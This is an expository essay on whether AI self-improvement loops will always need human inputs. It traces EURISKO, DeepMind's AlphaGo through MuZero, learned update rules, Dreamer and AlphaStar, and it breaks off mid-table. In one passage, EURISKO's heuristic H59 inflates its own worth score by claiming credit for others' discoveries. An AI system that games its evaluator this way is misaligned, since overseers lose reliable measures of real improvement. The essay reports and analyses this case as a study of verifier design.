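# Whether AI Improvement Loops Will Always Need Human Inputs

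## The parts of an improvement loop and what people supply

An AI improvement loop repeatedly uses an AI system's own outputs to improve that system or its successor. Examples include a chess program that learns from games against itself and a language model that trains on its own correct answers. In the most extreme case, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement.

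People have always supplied something to these loops, whether by writing the examples a system started from, setting the problems, checking the answers or deciding which results to keep. Some of these contributions have since become unnecessary. AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, first learned from records of human games, but its successors did without them. Whether the other contributions can also be removed is an open question. It matters because some forecasts of AI progress assume that the working hours of human researchers limit how fast AI can develop AI.

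### One round of the loop

Take a model that is learning to make computer programs run faster. Someone or something sets a problem by supplying a slow program, and the model rewrites it. A verifier, which is whatever judges if an output is correct or good, runs the new version, compares its results with the old ones and times it. The selection step then chooses which outputs to keep and build on. Finally, the update changes the model's weights, its instructions or the code around it, and the next round starts from there.

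Automated AI research follows the same loop with larger steps. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a basic version in which an agent proposes a change to the training code, trains a model with it from start to finish, and adopts the change only if the model scores better. The paper's own system adds a judge that ranks the candidate changes before any training and lets only the top one through, so selection can come before the verifier as well as after it.

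People can step in at every point:

| Point in the round | What people can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | Starting data | Records of games between strong players |
| Before the first round | Rules | The legal moves in chess |
| Setting the problem | Problems | A teacher writes a thousand algebra questions |
| Answering | Demonstrations | An expert writes a model answer to imitate |
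| Judging | A verifier | An engineer writes tests that a program must pass |
| Selecting | Selection | A researcher reads ten results and continues two |
| Updating | The learning method | A researcher decides to train only on correct answers |
| All rounds | The standard | A company decides that "better" means fewer complaints |

The standard is the measure of "better" that determines whether the loop is improving, and the verifier only estimates it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. Call the current agent $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$. The standard is a true score $J$, which may be impossible to compute because it can depend on everything a program would ever do. The verifier is a gate $V(p,q)$, an automatic procedure that always finishes and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The loop replaces $p$ with $q$ whenever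 $V(p,q)=1$, but $q$ is a real improvement only if $J(q)>J(p)$. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that a bounded test can measure while lowering the true score.

If candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that a person would judge candidates any better.

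Improvement loops differ in how much of the checking they leave to people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats every loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and sorts loops into three groups by who validates the changes. In the first, a person reviews each change; in the second, the signal is automatic but people audit the outcomes and control deployment; in the third, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey fall into the second group. In *CARE* (2026), a typical example, a customer-service agent traces its own errors and retrains automatically, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches customers.

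*Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own instructions, uses people more sparingly. An edit takes effect automatically if performance drops by no more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks and the cost is at most 1.5 times what it was before. But a person has to review any edit that improves performance by more than 0.3, presumably because a gain that large more often comes from a broken test than from a real breakthrough.

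### EURISKO and its author

By 1981, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had a complete loop running, and he was one of its parts. His program EURISKO worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and stored them in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so heuristics could revise other heuristics. Lenat entered the program in a national tournament for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO's fleet won in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and the program won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet.

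In each round, according to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program designed fleets and simulated a battle between two of them, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then identified the differences between winner and loser and proposed several candidate rules, any one of which would have favored the winning design. It tested the candidates against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each obeyed one candidate and broke the others, and had them fight. The surviving rules guided the next set of mutations. After some 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program had its winning fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small weapons. The game's designers had modeled the problem and concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best.

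Before the loop started, Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, such as weapons and types of damage, and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone.

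That 60 percent includes two kinds of human contribution. Lenat writes that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the significance of most of them. He recognized the rest, which the program may never have done on its own. He also caught errors in the new rules that would have wasted a great deal of time before EURISKO corrected them, which implies that it would have corrected them eventually and that his help saved time. Lenat reports no run without the morning cull, so the paper doesn't show how much each kind of help contributed.

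For decades nobody else could find out either. Lenat guarded the source code and later said he had kept no copy, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A search prompted by an online chat in November 2023 found the code in public archives, and the GitHub user seveno4 reports in the repository *EURISKO* that it runs again.

EURISKO also produced an early case of a verifier diverging from the standard it was meant to apply. The program gave every heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been, and one new heuristic, H59, quickly reached 999. It did so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. In the notation of Moser and colleagues, H59 had raised $V$ without raising $J$. To prevent this, Lenat added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. *Infinity Machine* has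 the same safeguard more than forty years later, a kernel whose files must stay byte-for-byte identical through every edit.

### Outside the loop does not mean human

An outside signal is any information that reaches a loop from beyond it, whether from a person, a game engine, a proof checker or a physical experiment. EURISKO's fleets, for example, were judged mostly by simulated battles and only occasionally by Lenat. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as improving itself if the loop runs without continuing human supervision, even when separate verifiers or teacher models help. Lenat considered the machine a better source than a person. He wrote that a human expert at a teletype could sometimes replace the outside world, but never quite as well as a field that the computer could represent internally.

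Human judgment can also enter a loop through work people did earlier, and that work is still a human input even if no one takes part while the loop runs. People wrote the Traveller regulations, and Lenat typed them in. A model trained on human ratings uses what it learned from them to grade answers in every round.

The environment people supply can limit what a loop discovers. Lenat's example is a discovery program attached to a simulator of Newtonian mechanics, which may find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but not Einstein's. A program that used observations from a telescope would not have that limit. EURISKO's discoveries were limited by the rules of its game. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, and the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. This design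 suited winning a tournament, which was the standard Lenat had chosen, but he conceded that little of it might apply to real ships.

The phrase "closed loop" causes the same confusion. Chen and colleagues use it for a loop in which no human reviews the changes. In the stricter sense, a closed loop receives no new information from outside once it has started. A robot laboratory that plans, runs and learns from its own chemistry experiments would be closed in the first sense but not the second.

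### Inputs that people pay for once, and inputs that they keep paying for

Lenat's 146 concepts cost the same whether EURISKO ran for a night or a year. His morning cull did not. If $F$ is the human time that goes in at the start and $r$ the human time that each round needs, then $n$ rounds cost

$$H(n) = F + rn, \qquad \frac{H(n)}{n} = \frac{F}{n} + r.$$

A large one-time input $F$ can delay a loop, but its share of each round shrinks toward zero as the loop runs longer. The recurring input $r$ doesn't shrink this way, so only $r$ ties the loop's pace to the number of people available. By the time of the 1983 paper, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design, which comes to roughly a hundred inspections at one every 12 hours. With ten times as many computers, Lenat would have had to do about a thousand inspections or give each night's work a tenth of the attention.

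Chen and colleagues make a related distinction using accounting terms. Checking final answers takes almost no resources, but it resembles an operating expense because the loop must do it again for each new problem. Correcting the procedure behind the answers takes more resources at first and is closer to a capital investment, since later problems can reuse the corrected procedure.

An input can be one-time on a narrow task and recurring on a wide one. New rules for the 1982 tournament made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless, although most of its general heuristics about the game survived. Each new field also needed its own knowledge: about 200 concepts for mathematics, and descriptions of 200 functions for programming. When Lenat turned EURISKO to chip design, the electrical engineer James Gibbons soon decided that it was working at too low a level, with individual charge carriers.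 The team moved it up to conduction paths, a correction that no battle simulator could have supplied. The work of setting up the problem therefore belongs in $F$ for a single game, but in $r$ for a program that is supposed to move from field to field.

### Two positions

The idea that improvement could someday no longer need people at all goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

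The first position is a more careful version of this. It holds that the human share of every input can fall toward zero without loss of performance. It allows a one-time input, even one as large as the written record of humanity, as long as nobody has to keep renewing it. Yang and colleagues likewise describe a system that people only start off. Jack Clark, who heads The Anthropic Institute, predicted a version of this position in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that someone can tell to make a better version of itself, and that will then do so entirely on its own. A person still gives the order, so the prediction could come true with $r$ close to zero and people still setting the standard.

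The second position comes in two forms. The weaker claim is that at least one input must come from outside the loop, and the stronger claim is that at least one must come from people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defends something like the weaker claim. He argues that something has to generate a signal and something has to change it, and that a fully enclosed system ends up like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. An experiment or a proof checker might meet that requirement without people. For the stronger claim, the usual candidate is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic suggests that taste might be just another capability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, but also allows that it might not come from more computing power and data.

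Evidence can count against either position if its defenders say in advance which input they mean. Suppose people stop supplying one input, the loop has to find a substitute, and performance drops. One drop proves little, since the next system may close the gap, but a gap that persists through several generations of better systems counts against the first position. Evidence counts against the second if a loop keeps improving after the supposedly indispensable input has stopped, by a measure that the loop cannot tamper with. The fact that people built the computers is not evidence that a loop still needs people. Success at a game whose rules and scoring people fixed beforehand also doesn't show that a loop could have chosen what to work on.

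## From AlphaGo to MuZero, 2016 to 2020: what each system stopped needing

Between 2016 and 2020, the London company DeepMind published four game-playing programs, and each after the first did without something people had supplied to its predecessor. AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero planned its moves without a copy of the rules. DeepMind (2017) described its ambition as superhuman performance in the most challenging domains "with no human input". None of the four programs achieved this, but their papers describe in unusual detail which human inputs were removed and which remained.

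### AlphaGo: imitation first

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how to narrow the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position.

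The policy network first learned to imitate people by predicting their next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It got 57.0 percent right on positions it hadn't trained on, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result. People also wrote code to compute features, which are facts about a position that Go players consider important, and gave these to the network as input. The features added little accuracy, since the network still got 55.7 percent right when given only the stones and recent moves, though small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

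A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. The team trained the value network last, starting with the human games. There were too few of them for this task, and the network memorized them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

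During a game, a tree search combined the networks by trying out moves and replies. It evaluated each new position with both the value network and a rollout, a very fast simulated game to the end, and giving the two results equal weight worked best. Rollout moves came from a crude predictor that people had built from small handmade patterns and trained on human moves. It predicted the human move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

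In AlphaGo's search, the network trained to imitate people did better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues guess that this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Someone who looked only at that result in early 2016 could reasonably have concluded that such systems would continue to need human games.

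AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 a later version, which DeepMind calls AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero: the search becomes the teacher

A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a program that no longer needed human games, hand-made features or rollouts. Its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history. A single network with weights $\theta$ took a position $s$ and returned both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the result. The weights started out random, so the moves in the first games made no sense.

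What makes learning possible is the tree search, which runs before every move. For each move $a$ that it considers in a position $s$, the search stores how often it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, the average evaluation of the positions that followed, $Q(s,a)$, and the probability that the network first gave the move, $P(s,a)$. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest value of

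$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The second part is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks with every visit, so the search begins with the network's suggestions and gradually shifts to moves that have worked. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and uses them to choose its move.

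The game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the network's estimate $v$ with the real result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the term is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. If there are only two moves, and the search gave them 70 and 30 percent while the network gave them 30 and 70, the term is 0.95. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its games.

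The program can learn from its own play because $z$ depends on the rules, whatever the network predicted, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked ahead. In the finished program, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with its search had 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games. Training moves the network toward the stronger play found with search, the better network then makes the search stronger, and the loop repeats. No information about Go beyond its rules enters the loop, so the skill has to come from computation on those rules.

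AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games, with no human intervention. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. It used 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

That score overstates what the program gained from dropping human data, because its designers had improved the network at the same time. Silver and colleagues tested the network changes separately and found that a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739,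 Master 4,858, and a larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, 5,185. About three quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero therefore came while the program still used human data. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which is strong evidence that the program no longer needed human games, but weaker evidence that they had been holding it back.

The team also trained an identical network only to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and stayed better at predicting what professionals would do, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later favored variants that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost immediately.

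People still supplied the rules, the legal moves in each position, the shape of the board and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They also had to replace human scoring, which is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories. Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any final position.

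Selection was automatic. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent. In EURISKO's loop, Lenat had done part of the selection himself each morning.

### AlphaZero: without the parts that only suited Go

Go suits this kind of network because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and a game can't normally end in a draw under the scoring AlphaGo Zero used. In chess, pawns only move forward, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and many games are drawn. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) therefore removed the steps that relied on features of Go and used the resulting program for chess, shogi and Go.

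AlphaZero no longer trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, as AlphaGo Zero had, even in Go. It predicted the expected result, counting a draw as 0, rather than the chance of winning. It used the same search settings for every game, except that it adjusted the random noise that makes it try unusual moves for the typical number of legal moves in each game. It also updated a single network continuously, so the loop no longer needed 400-game matches between versions to choose which one to keep.

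More self-play could make up for some of the loss from not using the Go board's symmetries. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go during training, over four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, and it won 60 of 100 games against the program from that run. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetries, but it shows that a program could do without them and still beat one that had used them.

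Chess was the more interesting test because people had spent decades improving chess programs. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, evaluated positions by features such as pawn structure and king safety, with weights that people had partly tuned by hand. Such programs also use a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these, and it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8.

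The short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. Training took longer for Go than for chess, lasting 34 hours in the 2017 paper and 13 days in the later version that DeepMind announced.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. The method was general, but each game needed a new network trained from scratch, and people had to describe the game to it. For chess, they laid out the possible moves as 73 grids of 8 by 8 squares: 56 for moves in straight lines and diagonals, 8 for knight moves, and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. They also set a maximum game length, after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw.

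### MuZero: planning without the rules

All of AlphaZero's planning depended on a perfect simulator. When the search tried a move, a program written by people worked out the next position, listed the legal replies and recognized when the game was over. Such simulators exist for board games but not for most real problems. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned one. Their program, MuZero, has three functions, which it trains together:

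$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers $s^0$ called a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$, and returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$, like AlphaZero's network, returns move probabilities and a value. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies $g$ five times without consulting the real game.

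The hidden state doesn't have to look like a board. Nothing in training requires that anyone could reconstruct the position from it. It only has to support good predictions, as the loss shows:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k_t) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Training takes a moment $t$ from a game that MuZero has already played, runs the next $K = 5$ real moves through $g$, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. The term $l^r$ compares the predicted reward with the real one, $u$. Board games give no points before the end, so this term drops out for them. The term $l^v$ compares the predicted value with $z$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in video games it is the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The term $l^p$ pulls the move probabilities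 toward those of the search, as in AlphaGo Zero. The last term again keeps the weights small.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Although MuZero trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, its learned model still let it play as well as AlphaZero with its perfect simulator when searches lasted up to 10 seconds.

MuZero also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the screen images and the score. On the usual scale, where random play is 0 percent and a human tester is 100 percent, its median was 2,041 percent, against 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best previous program. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Planning helped less here than in Go. Beyond about 100 simulations per move, more search brought no improvement, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

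MuZero failed completely at some games, which the median does not show. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0.4 in *Venture*, where the tester scored 1,188. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. The score is as easy to read as in any other game, but a program that starts with random play almost never changes it, so the loop gets nothing to learn from. R2D2 scored 2,061, so some programs of the time could earn points in the game.

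MuZero planned without the rules of the game, but its training still depended on them. Every move it played went to an environment, a program that contained the rules and returned the next position and the result. The environment also supplied the legal moves at the root of the search, the position in which MuZero had to move. Deeper in the search MuZero could consider any move, but it quickly learned not to predict illegal ones because they never appeared in its games. For chess, somebody still had to write the rules into the environment. Planning without rules is real progress for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, because the world responds to their actions without anyone having to program its rules.

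People also chose the games, the network architecture, the search method and how to encode moves. Some knowledge of the rules entered through their choice of inputs. The team gave MuZero the last 8 positions in Go and shogi, but the last 100 in chess so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can end in a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a designer has to know this rule to choose 100.

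| Input from people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions | None | None | None |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the legal moves at the root |
| Rules in the training environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
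| Winning condition or score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network architecture and search method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of games | Go | Go | Go, chess, shogi | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

### Marcus's objection

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero say that the programs learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed. (He calls AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together "AlphaStar", a name that DeepMind later gave to an unrelated program for the video game StarCraft II.) Marcus treats the ability of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

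$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e).$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. This $r$ is unrelated to rewards or to the recurring human time in the earlier cost formula. A true blank slate would have $r$ and $k$ at zero and $a$ near zero, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. It would learn everything else from experience.

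AlphaGo Zero doesn't come close to that. Its programmers built in the tree search, which counts toward both $a$ and $r$. They also built in the board, the rules, the symmetries and convolution, a network structure that recognizes the same pattern anywhere on the board. People knew to remove the symmetries for chess, where they would have hurt. The team included Fan Hui and ten people who co-wrote the original AlphaGo paper, so it knew a good deal about what a Go program needs. Marcus concludes that AlphaGo shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", the reverse of what DeepMind had claimed.

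Marcus is right on the facts, and DeepMind's own papers list most of these items. The Elo measurements also support him, because two design decisions by people were worth about 1,200 points. Another of his arguments rests on a guess about DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no rules, game-specific representations or tree search and so was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the program on Go, that it failed, and that the company did not report the failure, but he offers no evidence. Still, the MuZero team later ran a related experiment on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that uses no search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

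Marcus's second point is that removing built-in parts until only a few are left shows only that those few are enough for that kind of task. Go, chess and shogi all have two players, no hidden information and no chance, and one side's gain is the other's loss. He doubted that the same parts would be enough for Diplomacy, where players have to form alliances, or for understanding language. He also expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems had.

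How much this matters for improvement loops depends on who has to supply each input and how often. Everything in $a$, $r$ and $k$ is supplied once. The loop needs $e$ in every round, and after AlphaGo the programs produced it themselves by playing. But a new task can require new built-in parts. For example, someone had to write a new description of the moves for each game AlphaZero played.

### Sutton, MuZero and a learned learning rule

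In 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that reads like an answer to Marcus, though it doesn't mention him. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but then search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computing power, overtake it. Chess and Go are two of his main examples.

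So Sutton and Marcus agree more than they seem to. Sutton also wants some things built in, including the tree search that Marcus offers as proof of built-in structure. They disagree about $k$, the knowledge of particular subjects, and what will happen to it. Marcus was describing the programs as they stood in early 2018, and Sutton how programs change over time. On game knowledge the series supports Sutton, because the later programs dropped the 30 million human positions, the hand-made features, the rollouts and the symmetries, and got stronger. It doesn't show that design stopped mattering, since at each step people found the more general method that made the older input unnecessary.

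MuZero overcame part of Marcus's objection. He had written that the AlphaGo programs could not learn a game's rules and relied entirely on programmers to supply them. Less than two years later, MuZero learned a working substitute for the rules and handled both board games and Atari with one algorithm. But his prediction about extra machinery held up fairly well, since in his terms MuZero reduced $k$ and increased $a$. It has a learned model that AlphaZero lacked, and the team used different settings for Atari, including a different loss for values and rewards, another way of sampling past experience, and 50 simulations per move instead of the 800 used for board games.

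That left $a$, and DeepMind has since automated part of it. People had designed the learning rule for every program in the series, such as AlphaGo Zero's rule of moving $v$ toward the result and $\mathbf{p}$ toward the search. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* discovered an entire update rule by letting a program interact with a set of environments. *Nature* published a much stronger version, called DiscoRL, in 2025. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) explains the central idea, which is that a second network, the meta-network, produces the targets toward which a game-playing agent adjusts its moves and internal predictions.

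The method has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, agents play games and learn from the meta-network's targets. In the outer loop, training changes the meta-network so that agents learning from it score higher. Google DeepMind ran this on the same 57 Atari games and named the resulting rule Disco57. On those games it beat the rules people had designed, averaging 13.86 on a scale where a human tester gets 1, with the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out. It also worked on games from ProcGen and Crafter, which were not used to discover it.

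People still chose the games used in the search for a learning rule, and the scores in those games determined which rules counted as better. People also designed the networks, wrote the outer loop, including the method by which it learns, and did a lot of engineering to make the calculation possible, such as reducing memory use and making every part of a run exactly repeatable. In every program from AlphaGo to MuZero, people had supplied the learning rule itself. Here the search produced the rule, and people supplied the more abstract setup for finding it. That setup doesn't have to be redone for each game. If Disco57 works on games that its designers never used, the human effort behind it was needed only once and covers a wider range of tasks than AlphaZero's move descriptions did.

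### A winning condition that is free to check

Over the course of these programs, people stopped supplying examples, features, symmetries, the choice between versions, the rules inside the search and finally the learning rule, but they still supplied the goal. The definition of a win at Go stayed the same from AlphaGo to MuZero, and no program could change it. AlphaGo Zero couldn't inflate its own score as EURISKO's H59 had, because separate code counted the territory.

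In a game, the verifier and the standard are also almost the same thing. If "better" means winning more often, playing games measures it directly. They differ slightly because a program that beats its own earlier versions could in principle have weaknesses that another opponent would find. Earlier researchers had worried that self-play might cycle without making progress for this reason. AlphaGo Zero's training showed no sign of this, and its matches against other programs confirmed that it had improved.

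Checking the result of each game also took almost no time or computation, though the papers barely mention this. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A person spending one minute judging each result would have needed about 84 years of nonstop work. Self-play could replace human games because it produced far more games than people ever had, and those games were useful only because each came with a correct result. Few tasks outside games have that property. DeepMind went back to using human-made material for AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, and AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs.

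## Wider tasks bring human inputs back, 2019 to 2024

The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland sees the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero as one case of a general pattern. A system trained on human examples does fairly well, and then a successor that learns by itself overtakes it. His other examples are the video game Minecraft and theorem proving, and he suggests that language models, which start from human text, could be next. He also makes the stronger claim that imitating people often gets reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to work at first, but that developers can usually drop the imitation once they know how to make the learning work.

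If that is right, human examples are a temporary aid in every field. Go fits this pattern well, but Minecraft and theorem proving fit it less well. In StarCraft II, which DeepMind worked on after Go, human games mattered throughout training.

### Minecraft with and without recordings

Every game of Minecraft has a new, randomly generated world. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. VPT, an earlier program from OpenAI, relied on recordings of human play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) described Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds without human examples. Like MuZero, Dreamer learns a model of its environment, and it practices on games that the model generates.

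Nobody showed Dreamer how to reach a diamond, but people still helped it. The team listed 12 milestones along the way and rewarded Dreamer at each one, which prevents the kind of failure that MuZero had at *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also made blocks easier to break, because a program that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) brought recordings back and set the next version, Dreamer 4, a harder task. Getting a diamond now took more than 20,000 raw mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 could not play the real game during training. The team ruled out real play because trial and error with a half-trained robot can be slow and dangerous. The earlier Dreamer had gotten all of its experience from the game itself, but Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings.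 It learned first to predict what happens next, then to imitate the recorded actions, and finally to do better than the recordings by practicing inside its own model.

### AlphaStar and its replays

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. A program has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 in Go, and a game takes thousands of actions.

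DeepMind's program for the game, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22 percent, and then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. This alone already placed it above 84 percent of human players. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself, but its training still used the human games. AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its choices drifted away from those of the network trained to imitate humans. In some games it also earned a bonus for following a strategy from a human replay, such as the order in which the player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

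AlphaStar needed human replays because it was unlikely to discover some strategies through its own exploration. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. Using aircraft well takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. The human replays kept AlphaStar trying such strategies until it could learn to use them.

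StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only its latest version may keep changing without improving. AlphaGo Zero had not faced this problem. The team therefore built a league of almost 900 players, including some that specialized in finding weaknesses in the main ones. It regularly reset these specialists to the network trained to imitate human players. DeepMind (2019) announced in October that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

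Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much each use of human data contributed, in a smaller experiment with one map and one matchup:

| Human data in training | Elo rating |
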